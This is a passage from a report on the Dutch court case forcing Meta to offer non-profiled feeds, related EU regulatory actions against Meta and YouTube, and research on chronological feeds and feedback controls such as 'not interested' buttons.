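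Bits of Freedom (2025) reported that Meta asked for a delay until 31 January and received one until 31 December. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) started from the principle that an order stays enforceable during an appeal, and required Meta to show that its interest in a delay outweighed Bits of Freedom's interest in enforcement. The court granted the suspension on 28 October, the day before the election that had made the case so urgent, so the vote took place under the old design.

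Bits of Freedom (2026) reported in February that most of Meta's Dutch users could now choose between the profiled feed and a chronological one. The changes were not due to reach the other 4 per cent or so until mid-March, because Meta was still fixing bugs.

### The appeal

Meta appealed, then withdrew all its substantive objections one working day before the hearing on 26 January, according to Bits of Freedom (2026). That left the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) to decide mainly whether the case was urgent and how large the penalties should be. On 10 March it held that claims meant to stop a continuing violation and protect people's freedom to gather information are urgent by nature, with or without an election.

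The appeal court also set a higher cap, €10 million, on the penalties Meta would owe if it disobeyed the order. These penalties are not a fine for breaking the Digital Services Act, though press reports and campaigners can make them sound like one. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old cap in 50 days, which the judges thought too weak an incentive for a company with its finances. It would reach the new cap in 100 days. Bits of Freedom had asked for a cap of €100 million.

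Bits of Freedom lost on several other points. On iPhones, Instagram puts the non-profiled feed behind a small downward arrow beside the words "For You", and Bits of Freedom argued that people would not realise what the arrow was for. The court accepted Meta's explanation that it is a common symbol for a drop-down menu. It also declined to consider the functions that disappear when a user leaves the profiled feed, because Bits of Freedom had not attached any claim to them. The court therefore left open whether a platform may make its non-profiled feed less useful in other ways, which may matter more than the arrow. People who lose easy access to their messages when they leave the profiled feed have a good reason to switch back, even if the app remembers their choice.

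The appeal court did not examine whether Meta had broken the law, because Meta had stopped contesting the point in that appeal. The finding of a breach stands, but only the first judge made it. Bits of Freedom's statement on the appeal quotes the court on Meta's "continuing unlawful conduct", and EDRi writes that the court confirmed it. In the English translation of the judgment, however, the word "alleged" comes before that phrase, and the judges were describing what the claims aimed to stop.

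### How far the ruling reaches

Meta still disputes the breach. A spokesperson said the company was confident that it complies with the Act and would contest the ruling in "full scale" proceedings, according to the Reuters report *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (Sterling, 2026). The courts have so far granted only interim relief, which a court could replace after a full hearing.

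On 21 May 2026 Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether lower courts applied the law correctly but does not reassess the facts. The appeal was still pending when Fabbri wrote, some time after July. He thinks a ruling for Bits of Freedom could set an important precedent for Articles 27 and 38 across the EU. This seems optimistic, since Meta withdrew its objections on those articles before the appeal court could rule on them, and a judgment about urgency would settle little about feeds. A victory for Meta would have a more immediate effect, because the company could then bring back the old design in the Netherlands.

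The orders cover only Dutch users, and Meta has changed its apps only for them. Dutch users who do nothing still get the profiled feed. Golunova's title refers to a right to set a chronological feed "as their default", which is true in the sense that the apps now keep a user's choice. The ruling helps people who already know that they want a different feed.

### Regulators or national courts

Meta has argued that the matter is for the European Commission and regulators at European level, "not for courts in individual countries", as quoted by Fabbri. The underlying worry is reasonable. If courts in 27 countries each wrote their own specifications for a button, platforms could face contradictory orders and users' rights would depend on where they live. To some extent they already do, since Instagram must now remember the choice of a user in Breda, in the Netherlands, but not that of one in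 Antwerp, about 50 kilometres away in Belgium.

Fabbri replies that private lawsuits are one way to enforce the Act, alongside action by the Commission, and he calls Meta's argument legally unsound. The text of the Act supports him. Article 82 forbids national courts to contradict a Commission decision on the same matter, a rule that would be unnecessary if they could not hear such cases. The Commission had made no decision on feed switches that the Amsterdam court could contradict. National courts can also refer questions to the EU Court of Justice, which addresses the worry that their rulings will diverge. In a reply to parliament published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government denied that the ruling had created a stricter national standard and noted that the EU Court of Justice has the final say on the Act.

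The practical argument for going to national courts is that they are faster. Bits of Freedom served its summons on 8 September 2025 and had its order 24 days later. The Irish regulator took 13 months just to open an investigation into a complaint that Bits of Freedom had helped to file in April 2025. The Commission has issued no official interpretation of Article 27(3), although its preliminary findings against Meta on addictive design in July 2026 criticised highly personalised recommendations. In August 2025 it was still looking for contractors to model how people use feed controls.

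EDRi argues that the Irish regulator, unlike a Dutch judge, could force Meta to comply throughout the EU.

### The Irish investigations

Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, opened separate investigations into Facebook and Instagram on 5 May 2026. It is examining whether users can select and change their feed directly and easily, as Article 27(3) requires, and whether the interfaces manipulate users away from the non-profiled option, contrary to Article 25(1). It cannot decide whether that option counts as a feed without profiling under Article 38, because the Act reserves enforcement of that article to the Commission.

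Meta disagrees with any suggestion of a breach and says it has offered a non-profiling option since 2023, according to the Irish Examiner's *Coimisiún na Meán launches investigations into Meta over ‘dark patterns’*. The existence of the option matters under Article 38, but it does not settle the investigations, which concern how easily people can find and keep it.

Fines can reach 6 per cent of turnover. Carolan (2026), in *Ireland Moves Deeper into DSA Oversight with New Meta Dark Patterns Probe*, puts that at up to $12 billion for each violation, based on Meta's revenue the year before. She also suggests that a decision could take two to three years, arriving in 2028 or 2029, and Meta could then appeal through the Irish courts. At the time the regulator was already facing 12 legal actions by technology companies.

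On 13 July 2026 the High Court in Dublin gave Meta's American parent company, Meta Platforms Inc, permission to challenge both of Coimisiún na Meán's investigations. According to Echo Live's *Facebook parent firm Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations*, the case rests partly on the claim that the Irish subsidiary, not the parent, is the sole provider of Facebook and Instagram in the EU. If so, the regulator has been investigating the wrong company. Meta had complained about national courts and wanted regulators to decide, but it is now asking a national court to stop a regulator. The new challenge is narrower than the earlier complaint and does not quite contradict it.

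Which company counts as the provider matters in practice. In the Dutch case, Bits of Freedom tried to bring in the American parent. The appeal court refused, although it acknowledged that the Irish subsidiary needs the parent's help to change the apps. Compliance with an order against the subsidiary alone therefore depends on that help. If an investigation names the parent, the parent could be held responsible too.

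Meta's challenge was due back in court in October, and no ruling has emerged since. Rulings in other cases have gone against its argument. Elon Musk and X Holdings Corp also argued that an Irish subsidiary was the sole provider when they contested a separate Irish investigation into how X handles complaints. Irish Legal News' *High Court* reports that Mr Justice Barry O'Donnell rejected their challenge in November 2026 and let the investigation proceed, but left them free to raise the same issues at the end if it goes against them. He intended his decision as a form of lead judgment that would allow shorter ones in other cases, according to The Irish Times' *High Court rejects Elon Musk’s ‘lead’ challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigation* (2026).

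Musk then lost a second challenge. O'Loughlin (2026) reported on 7 December, in *Elon Musk fails in second challenge against Irish media watchdog*, that lawyers had successfully argued that "provider" can cover more than one legal entity. Meta's corporate structure differs from X's, and the court may yet distinguish them, but the general claim that only one company can be the provider now looks hard to defend in Dublin.

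### The complaint against YouTube

EDRi filed its complaint against Google, YouTube's owner, with the Belgian regulator in March 2026. It had examined YouTube's website and mobile apps the month before, and the only way it found to get recommendations without profiling was to switch off YouTube History. Users who do that lose the record of everything they have watched. When users set up an account, Google lets them choose not to save a history. It warns them that this will make recommendations in other Google products worse, but does not mention that it also gives them a non-profiled feed, or that such a feed exists.

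EDRi sees breaches of all three provisions and relies on the Amsterdam ruling, which has therefore had some influence outside the Netherlands, although it isn't binding there. EDRi wants Google to make the choice directly accessible, put non-profiled recommendations on YouTube's landing page, stop nudging people back to profiled ones, and describe the option in clear language.

These are one side's allegations, and Google could argue that stopping YouTube from collecting watch history is the most thorough way to end profiling, because the profile is built from that history. But people also use their history to find videos they saw last week, and YouTube could keep the list for that purpose without using it to rank anything. Meta's old design made users repeat their choice, while YouTube's makes them give up a feature they may want to keep. The Amsterdam judges did not decide whether a platform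 may attach that kind of loss to the choice.

Google's EU base is in Ireland, so the Belgian regulator's main task under the Act is to assess the complaint and, where appropriate, pass it on to Coimisiún na Meán. Only the Commission could make a finding under Article 38.

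## Chronological feeds in experiments

Meta's Dutch users can now keep a chronological feed once they choose it. Researchers have studied how such a feed affects people by switching them between feeds and by asking them about the posts in each. The three main studies cover Facebook and Instagram in 2020 and Twitter, later X, in 2023. All three focused mostly on politics, so they provide less evidence on overload than their size might suggest.

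### What time order changes

A chronological feed removes the predictions, the posts from strangers, and any adjustments built into the ranking score, such as X's deduction for repeated posts by the same author.

Removing posts from accounts a user doesn't follow greatly reduces the number available to show. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* estimates that a platform like Twitter gets about 400 million new posts a day, of which a user reads a few hundred. Someone who follows a hundred accounts may have only a few hundred posts waiting, so a chronological feed can run out.

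Within this smaller supply, the space an account gets depends on how often it posts. If account $i$ posts $r_i$ times a day, its share of the feed is

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}$$

Suppose Ana follows 100 accounts. Of these, 95 belong to friends who post once a day, and the other five, a newspaper and four commentators, each post 40 times a day. She receives 295 posts a day, 68 per cent of them from those five accounts. If she opens the app once a day and reads the newest 50 posts, she sees about the last four hours of posts and misses five out of six of her friends' posts. If the five busy accounts double their output while her friends post as often as before, the five accounts' share rises to 81 per cent and she misses nine out of ten of her friends' posts.

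Ana could unfollow the newspaper, but then she would lose all its posts. The platform could instead limit each account to a few posts per visit. This would stop the flooding, but the feed would no longer be in strict time order.

Real feeds show a pattern consistent with flooding. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, collected the first 100 posts that several hundred X users would have seen in each type of feed. News outlets wrote 26.7 per cent of the posts in chronological feeds and 11.3 per cent in ranked ones. They publish all day, which gives them more space in a chronological feed, but X's ranking may also have shown them less for other reasons. The median post had 40 likes in the chronological feeds and 933 in the ranked feeds, so time order also shows users more posts that few people react to.

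### Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election

Andrew Guess of Princeton University and colleagues published the largest of the three studies in *Science* in 2023. Academics planned it with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). The researchers gave a random group on each platform a chronological feed for three months, and the rest kept the usual ranking.

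According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), the research team expected chronological feeds to reduce affective polarisation (dislike of supporters of the opposing party) and bring people's views on issues closer together. They also expected the feeds to reduce people's knowledge of the campaign and their participation in politics.

People with chronological feeds spent about 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham et al., 2024). In an earlier internal test at Facebook, the drop was only 3 per cent after ten days but was still growing when the test ended. Short trials may therefore underestimate how much chronological feeds reduce use.

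Some of the saved time went to competitors. Iyer reports that participants with chronological feeds spent 2.2 hours (36 per cent) more on TikTok and 5.6 hours (20 per cent) more on YouTube over the whole study, or about five minutes a day in total.

The content of the feeds also changed. On Facebook, the amount of political content rose by about 15 per cent. The share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. Like-minded sources supplied 48.1 per cent of what people saw instead of 53.7 per cent, and politically opposed sources supplied 18.7 per cent instead of 20.7 per cent. More content came from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023).

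Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* attributes the increase in untrustworthy content to the loss of a rule in Meta's ranking that demotes sources which repeatedly share misinformation. The chronological feed removed that rule along with the ranking's predictions.

After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarisation, views on issues, political knowledge or participation. The team suggested that three months might have been too short, and pointed out that the participants' friends still had ranked feeds, which influenced what those friends passed on.

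### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

The study compared a chronological feed with Facebook's usual ranking, but that ranking was altered for much of the period. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the news feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The *Science* paper did not report these changes.

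Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to count views of news articles from more than a thousand outlets. From election day, 3 November 2020, until early March 2021, the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24 per cent lower than at other times. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so 51 of its 91 days fell within this period. Guess and colleagues had reported 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one (equivalently, the chronological feed had over two thirds more). Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of this difference.

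A rough calculation suggests that the emergency changes do not account for the whole difference. If a ranked feed has 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, the chronological feed has 69 per cent more than the ranked one. If the emergency changes cut the ranked feed's share by 24 per cent on 51 of the 91 days, the chronological feed would still have had about 46 per cent more than Facebook's ordinary ranking. If the cut had applied on all 91 days, the figure would be about 29 per cent. These figures are only a guide, because they mix two definitions of "untrustworthy" and because a surge of election rumours could have hidden part of the drop.

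Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that the results might have been different "if a different content ranking system were used" for comparison. That is a fair defence of the method, but it does not address the objection from Bagchi's group that the comparison changed halfway through without readers knowing.

This criticism applies less to the finding on attitudes. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports another experiment from the same election, which cut people's exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70 per cent. The cut had no measurable effect on many outcomes the researchers had specified in advance. The average user already saw little of this material, and a few users saw most of it. Since a cut this large made no detectable difference, the smaller one from the emergency changes is unlikely to have hidden a political effect of the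 feed. However, both experiments took place during an unusually bitter campaign, when many people's opinions may already have been fixed.

Meta's involvement in the project is another reason for caution. The company could reject research designs only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and it could not censor findings. But Michael Wagner, an academic who observed the collaboration, concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence, according to Iyer. Wagner also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked. Researchers register their plans in advance, but platforms do not register changes to their ranking, so a company that knows it is being studied could improve its feed during the study.

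### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked people about individual posts instead of changing their feeds. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. The researchers also retrieved the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. They showed participants both sets in random order and asked about each tweet.

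The study gives its results in standard deviations, which measure how much answers typically vary. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Compared with the newest tweets, the ranked ones expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). They also made readers feel angrier (0.27), slightly happier (0.12) and worse about their political opponents (0.17).

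For each tweet, participants said whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, they rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 higher than the tweets in time order. For political tweets, they rated the ranked ones 0.18 lower. The ranking therefore seems to have worked reasonably well except on politics, where it selected tweets that people reacted to but would rather have avoided.

Milli and colleagues also tested a third feed, made up of the ten tweets each person most wanted from the same pool of about 20. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's own feed. It showed fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Asking people what they want can make a feed more pleasant without making it fairer to their opponents. The test was limited because Twitter's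 ranking had chosen about half of the pool, which may have contained few civil tweets from opponents.

Participants did not use any of these feeds day to day, and they were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a mismatch between X's feed and users' values, which suggests that the gap between what users react to and what they want to see has not closed.

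### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Guess and colleagues switched users from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues tested switches in both directions on X. They did not need the company's cooperation because X let users choose between the two feeds. In the summer of 2023, they recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people.

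Before the experiment began, 24 per cent of these participants used the chronological feed. Of that group, 580 switched to the ranked feed and 626 stayed. Of those who started on the ranked feed, 1,841 switched to the chronological feed and 1,918 stayed.

Switching the algorithm on moved some opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Affective polarisation and party loyalty did not change. The shift seems to have occurred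 mainly among Republicans and independents.

Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. The test of switching it off had about three times as many participants as the test of switching it on, so a small sample cannot explain the difference.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that people followed. Posts by political activists made up 27.3 per cent of X's ranked feed, against 21.5 per cent of the chronological feed. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow some of the conservative activists they saw there. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, and by the end these people's chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched.

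A chronological feed can still reflect the ranking algorithm's earlier recommendations, because users keep following accounts they found through it. Suppose Ana followed a political commentator she didn't know after the ranked feed showed her one of his posts. When she switches to time order, the algorithm stops recommending commentators to her, but his posts keep arriving because she follows him. If he posts 40 times a day, she may even see more of him than before.

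The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. No participant switched the algorithm on and then off again during the study. The evidence that switching off changes little comes from different participants, who had built up their lists of followed accounts under the ranked feed before the study and hardly changed them in seven weeks. The data on followed accounts are also limited. Only 2,387 participants shared theirs, and the reported percentages imply that about 32 of 270 people who switched the algorithm on followed a conservative account by the end, compared with about 23 of 286 who did not switch it on.

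People who had chosen the chronological feed may also have been more open to influence by the ranked one for some other reason. They were older and better educated on average, and used X more often. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues concede that they could not measure every difference, such as a person's desire for control.

Studies of people who left a platform provide some support, but it is indirect because leaving removes the followed accounts as well as the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation.

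### Why the results differ

| Study | Platform and date | Comparison | Use or satisfaction | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, late 2020 | Ranked feed switched off for three months | 20% and 10% less time | No significant change |
| Milli and colleagues | Twitter, February 2023 | Ten tweets from each feed, rated once | Ranked tweets slightly preferred overall, political ones less so | Worse feelings about opponents just after reading |
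| Gauthier and colleagues | X, summer 2023 | Ranked feed switched on or off for seven weeks | Engagement up when switched on, no significant change when switched off | Some opinions moved right when switched on, none when switched off |

The Meta and X experiments both switched the algorithm off for people who were used to it, and neither detected a political effect. Their results appear to conflict because the X study also switched the algorithm on, and detected an effect when it did. The Meta result therefore cannot establish that Facebook's ranking never influenced anyone's politics, since the ranking may have done so years earlier through the friends, Pages and groups people acquired.

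The studies also measured different outcomes. Milli and colleagues measured how people felt about their opponents just after reading a particular tweet, while the other two studies measured general attitudes after weeks or months. A tweet can briefly annoy people without having a lasting effect. Affective polarisation is hard to change, but experiments that re-ranked hostile posts on X did change it.

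Platforms also rank posts by different criteria. In 2020, Facebook demoted unreliable sources, while in 2023, X favoured activists over news outlets. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content long before Elon Musk bought the company, so his ownership may not explain X's conservative tilt.

X has since replaced its ranking system, so the figures from 2023 describe a feed that no longer exists. The asymmetry may outlast the direction of the political shift, because it depends on people continuing to follow the same accounts, which they can do however the feed ranks posts.

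### Time, volume and satisfaction

Most of these outcomes have little to do with overload. People can feel overloaded by posts from moderate friends, and their opinions about Ukraine don't measure whether their feeds are too long. The relevant outcomes are time, volume and satisfaction.

The Meta study is the strongest evidence that a chronological feed reduces the time people spend on a platform. Whether it reduces excess use depends on whether people wanted to spend less time there. In the invented example used earlier for Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a session of 14 items left the user 1 unit better off. Cutting the session by 20 per cent leaves 11.2 items. If the session is shorter because the feed is less moreish, the benefit rises to 3.8. If it is shorter because the posts are less interesting, the benefit falls to −0.4, and the user would be better off not visiting at all. Logs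 of time spent would look the same in either case. Participants' extra time on TikTok and YouTube suggests that at least some of them still wanted something to watch.

The X experiment found a much weaker effect on use. Of the people who switched to a chronological feed, 78.9 per cent said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 80.5 per cent of those who kept the ranked feed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Self-reports are less reliable than Meta's records, and X's users may differ from Facebook's. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that a chronological feed would cut time spent on another platform by 20 per cent.

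The evidence on volume is weaker. Milli and colleagues compared ten tweets from each feed, so their design held volume constant. The Meta team tested hypotheses about polarisation, knowledge and participation, and a fall in time spent does not measure how many unread posts were waiting. In the X study, people who already used the chronological feed were on the platform more often and were more likely to use it for serious news. They may have been the users best able to cope with a large number of posts, or those most determined to see everything.

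Milli's participants liked the two feeds almost equally, apart from the political tweets. Neither switch in the X experiment significantly affected general wellbeing, but that is an indirect measure of satisfaction with a feed, since wellbeing depends on much else. A chronological feed may suit people who want less provocation or a clear point to stop scrolling, but it removes the selection that keeps the number of posts manageable for someone who follows too many busy accounts.

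### If everyone switched

Each of these studies changed the feeds of individual participants while most other people on the platform kept the ranked feed. Participants with chronological feeds therefore still read posts by authors who had learned what the ranking rewards. If a platform switched everyone to a chronological feed, that incentive would disappear, but authors would gain space by posting more often, so commentators and newspapers would have reason to increase their output. A person who switches alone avoids most of this increase because few authors adapt to one reader. Studies of individual switching over seven weeks or three months therefore cannot show how badly more frequent posting would overload feeds if everyone switched.

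Switching all users to chronological feeds could also have benefits that the experiments did not measure. Milli and colleagues note that engagement-based ranking encourages people to produce the content it favours, which then appears in chronological feeds too. Without the ranking, people might gradually write fewer provocative posts. New users would choose which accounts to follow without its recommendations, whereas the participants in all three studies came from a platform where ranking had influenced those choices for years.

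*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates giving every user a chronological feed. Engagement falls by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, the same direction of change that Gauthier and colleagues found, but it rises in about a third of the simulated months. People's retweets also spread more evenly over the accounts they already retweet, instead of concentrating on those that similar users favour. All of the simulated change comes from users redistributing their attention among these accounts, not from authors posting more often, for example 80 times a day instead of 40.

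## Filters, feedback buttons and written instructions

In a chronological feed, Ana can mute busy accounts. Muting the newspaper and the four commentators would cut her feed from 295 posts a day to 95. Muting works in a ranked feed too, but the system can replace the muted posts with posts from strangers. Most large platforms offer a range of controls like this, which let users correct the platform's selection without replacing its ranking.

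### What each control changes

Filters such as muting remove matching posts regardless of their scores. Meta's *User Control* (2026) lists several filters for the company's apps. Users can mute an account while still following it, or "snooze" suggested posts for 30 days. They can also add words or emojis to a "Hidden Words" list, which hides suggested posts that contain them in captions or hashtags.

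A "not interested" button is weaker. It adds one piece of evidence about the user's tastes, which the system weighs against everything else she does. The cooking clip in Ana's feed scored 0.50. Suppose the system also predicts whether she will watch a video to the end, and gives that prediction a weight of 1. Ana has finished nearly every cooking clip she has seen, so the system puts the probability at 0.9. This raises the clip's score to 1.40, ahead of the insult, which stays at 0.85 because it is a text post with no video to finish.

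Ana now presses "not interested" on the clip. This triples the predicted chance that she will reject the next one, from 0.01 to 0.03. The next cooking clip scores

$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 10 + 0.90 \times 1 - 0.03 \times 20 = 1.00$$

and still comes first. If each further click adds another 0.02, a second click drops cooking clips to second place with 0.60, and a third drops them to fourth with 0.20. Meanwhile, every clip she finishes can push the prediction back the other way.

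The step sizes in this example are invented, whereas a real system learns them from data. But the example shows why one click on "not interested" does not cancel 79 likes on X, even though Mick reads its negative weight as about 79 times the size of a like's. X multiplies this weight by the predicted probability of a click, so a click affects later posts only as far as it changes that prediction.

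Topic sliders and written instructions avoid some of this guesswork because the user states her interests directly. If Ana asks for less cooking, the system could subtract a fixed amount from every cooking clip's score, or retrieve fewer cooking clips to rank. The platform still decides how much weight to give her request relative to a month of her viewing history.

### Errors and upkeep in word filters

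Meta illustrates Hidden Words lists with the example of a vegetarian who hides suggested posts containing "meat", "steak" or "carnivore diet". A filter on "meat" may also hide a recipe for meat-free burgers, and it will let through a video of a steak cooking if its caption is just "dinner".

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), an audit of TikTok, gives some evidence of how often text matching fails. The researchers needed to sort videos by topic but decided against matching hashtags because many videos have none, new ones appear often, and people use code words to avoid suppression. Instead, they had a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, read each video's description, hashtags and uploader profile. The model found 79 per cent of the videos that a majority of four human raters classed as cooking, 89 per cent of those classed as fitness and 92 per cent of those classed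 as sports betting. Almost everything it picked out was correct. The raters worked from the same text, so both they and the model could have missed videos whose subject was clear only from the pictures. Newer models would probably do better, but a plain word list uses less information than GPT-3.5 did.

Posts that a filter misses are easier to notice than posts it removes by mistake. Ana sees every steak that gets past her filter, but she never sees the burger recipe it removed. She therefore has a reason to add words and little reason to delete any, so her list may gradually hide more posts she would have liked.

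Keyword filters also require work from the user. Someone who wants no reminders of a bereavement must list the words that would bring it up, then revise the list as people's language changes. Earlier research reviewed in *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) found that even people who are keen to set up such controls tend to forget to maintain them.

### Two audits of YouTube's buttons

The best-known test of feedback buttons is Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, published in 2022. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, recruited 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. The extension randomly assigned volunteers to groups. Depending on the group, pressing the button sent YouTube a dislike, a "not interested", a "don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the watch history. In the control group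 it sent nothing.

Mozilla's chapter *Meager and inadequate* describes how researchers tested YouTube's controls by pairing each rejected video with the videos recommended afterwards. Their assistants judged whether about 40,000 of these pairs were too similar. The best control prevented 43 per cent of these similar recommendations, while "not interested" prevented only 11 per cent.

In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) reported much larger effects. In August 2022 they ran 139 automated accounts, each of which watched 40 videos on one of four subjects: the alt-right, opposition to religion, the American left or the American right. Each account then repeated one strategy 40 times to get rid of the subject. They recorded the top ten recommendations on YouTube's homepage before and after.

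| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the subject's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike a video already watched | 12% (any dislike) | 45% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

"Not interested" was the least effective button in Mozilla's audit but the most effective in the audit that used automated accounts. Persistence probably explains much of the difference. The automated accounts pressed the button whenever the subject appeared on the homepage, up to 40 times, and watched nothing more about it. Mozilla's volunteers pressed it on whatever annoyed them and then used YouTube as they liked, which could include watching similar videos. In Ana's example, the automated accounts clicked many times and stopped finishing cooking clips, while a volunteer might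 click once and finish the next five.

The results for "don't recommend channel" fit this explanation. One click should be enough to block a channel, so repeated clicks add less, and the two audits roughly agree on that button. But the audits measured different things, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

The audits also covered different parts of YouTube. Mozilla included the recommendations beside a playing video, which feedback changed less than it changed the homepage. Liu and colleagues found that no strategy had a significant effect on these recommendations, perhaps because the video on screen largely determines what appears beside it. The automated accounts also had more unwanted videos to remove. Their chosen subject filled between 20 and 37 per cent of the homepage after the first phase, whereas in Mozilla's control group only about 2.3 per cent of later recommendations resembled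 a given rejected video.

Mozilla's figures are the better guide to what an ordinary click achieves. Liu's figures show what a determined user might achieve, but each result for one subject and strategy comes from only five accounts and 50 recommendations. Both audits are several years old, and YouTube may have since changed how it handles the buttons.

A YouTube spokesperson objected to Mozilla's study, saying that the controls block a particular video or channel, not a whole topic, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want it*. This fairly describes the channel button. After the automated accounts used it, 10 to 24 per cent of their homepage recommendations were still on the subject, almost all from channels they had not blocked. The spokesperson's description does not fit the "not interested" button, which also reduced recommendations from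 similar channels that the accounts had never clicked on.

Removing videos from the watch history came second in both audits. It withdraws evidence that the user liked something, leaving less to offset a negative signal. It also takes the most work of the four, because the user has to leave the recommendation, open the history page and find the video. In Liu's accompanying survey, 44 per cent of respondents had not known that "not interested" existed, so even the easier controls do little for many people.

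### TikTok and the return of unwanted videos

Kaplan and colleagues tested how TikTok's feed responds when a user changes her mind. They ran the app on simulated Android phones and copied one account's viewing history to new accounts. They could then vary the behaviour of several accounts with identical histories, so any large difference between the feeds should come from that behaviour.

In the first comparison, all the copied accounts had been watching cooking videos. For those that kept watching them, 30.5 per cent of the videos in the feed were about cooking. Skipping cooking videos reduced the share to 16 per cent, and marking them "not interested" reduced it to 4.75 per cent, about as low as in accounts that had never shown any interest in cooking.

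The accounts that used the button watched each cooking video before rejecting it. So on TikTok, a "not interested" click can outweigh the watch time on the same video if the user clicks every time. Ana's single click fails because the dozens of clips she finished and never rejected outweigh it.

Kaplan and colleagues then repeated the test five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. In 10 of the 15 runs, the button reduced videos on the subject significantly more than skipping did. After 200 videos, some accounts stopped rejecting videos on the subject and started watching them again. The researchers counted a relapse when such an account received significantly more of these videos than an identical account that kept rejecting them. Accounts that had only skipped videos relapsed in 11 of the 15 runs, compared with 5 of 15 for accounts that had used the button.

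Someone who starts watching cooking videos again may want more of them, so a relapse is not necessarily a fault. But for a person trying to stop gambling, a single evening's lapse could bring the betting videos back. The system cannot distinguish the two cases from viewing behaviour, which is the problem Kleinberg and colleagues described. Betting was the subject least likely to return, with two relapses after skipping and one after using the button.

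The simulated users were more consistent than people are, and they never took up a new interest that might have replaced the old one. Kaplan's team therefore accept that the button can have a measurable effect and still disappoint real users. The button is also hard to find, because users have to open the "Share" menu or press and hold the video. The team's figures may also become outdated. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of the app were difficult to reproduce and that their findings dated quickly.

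### Resetting the feed

A reset is meant to clear the data behind a user's recommendations all at once. Meta announced one for Instagram's main feed, Reels and Explore page in *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* (2024). Once the earlier data is removed, the system starts to personalise recommendations again from new activity, according to MacRumors' *Instagram Tests Recommendations Reset for Fresh Start* (2024). Fortune (2024) pointed out that the reset does not delete the user's data from the app, so it can refresh a stale feed but does little for privacy.

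Instagram also invites people to review the accounts they follow when they reset their recommendations. This matters because followed accounts can preserve the influence of an earlier ranking, as Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X suggested.

How long Ana's reset lasts depends on what she does next. In Kaplan's audit, new TikTok accounts searched for cooking, watched 25 of the results, and then watched every cooking video in the main feed. Cooking made up 44.5 per cent of the next 200 videos, compared with 8.5 per cent for accounts that skipped everything. If Instagram adapts at a similar speed, Ana's old feed could be back within a few evenings. Kaplan's team did not test TikTok's own refresh function, and there seems to be no independent audit of either company's reset.

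### Topic lists and written requests

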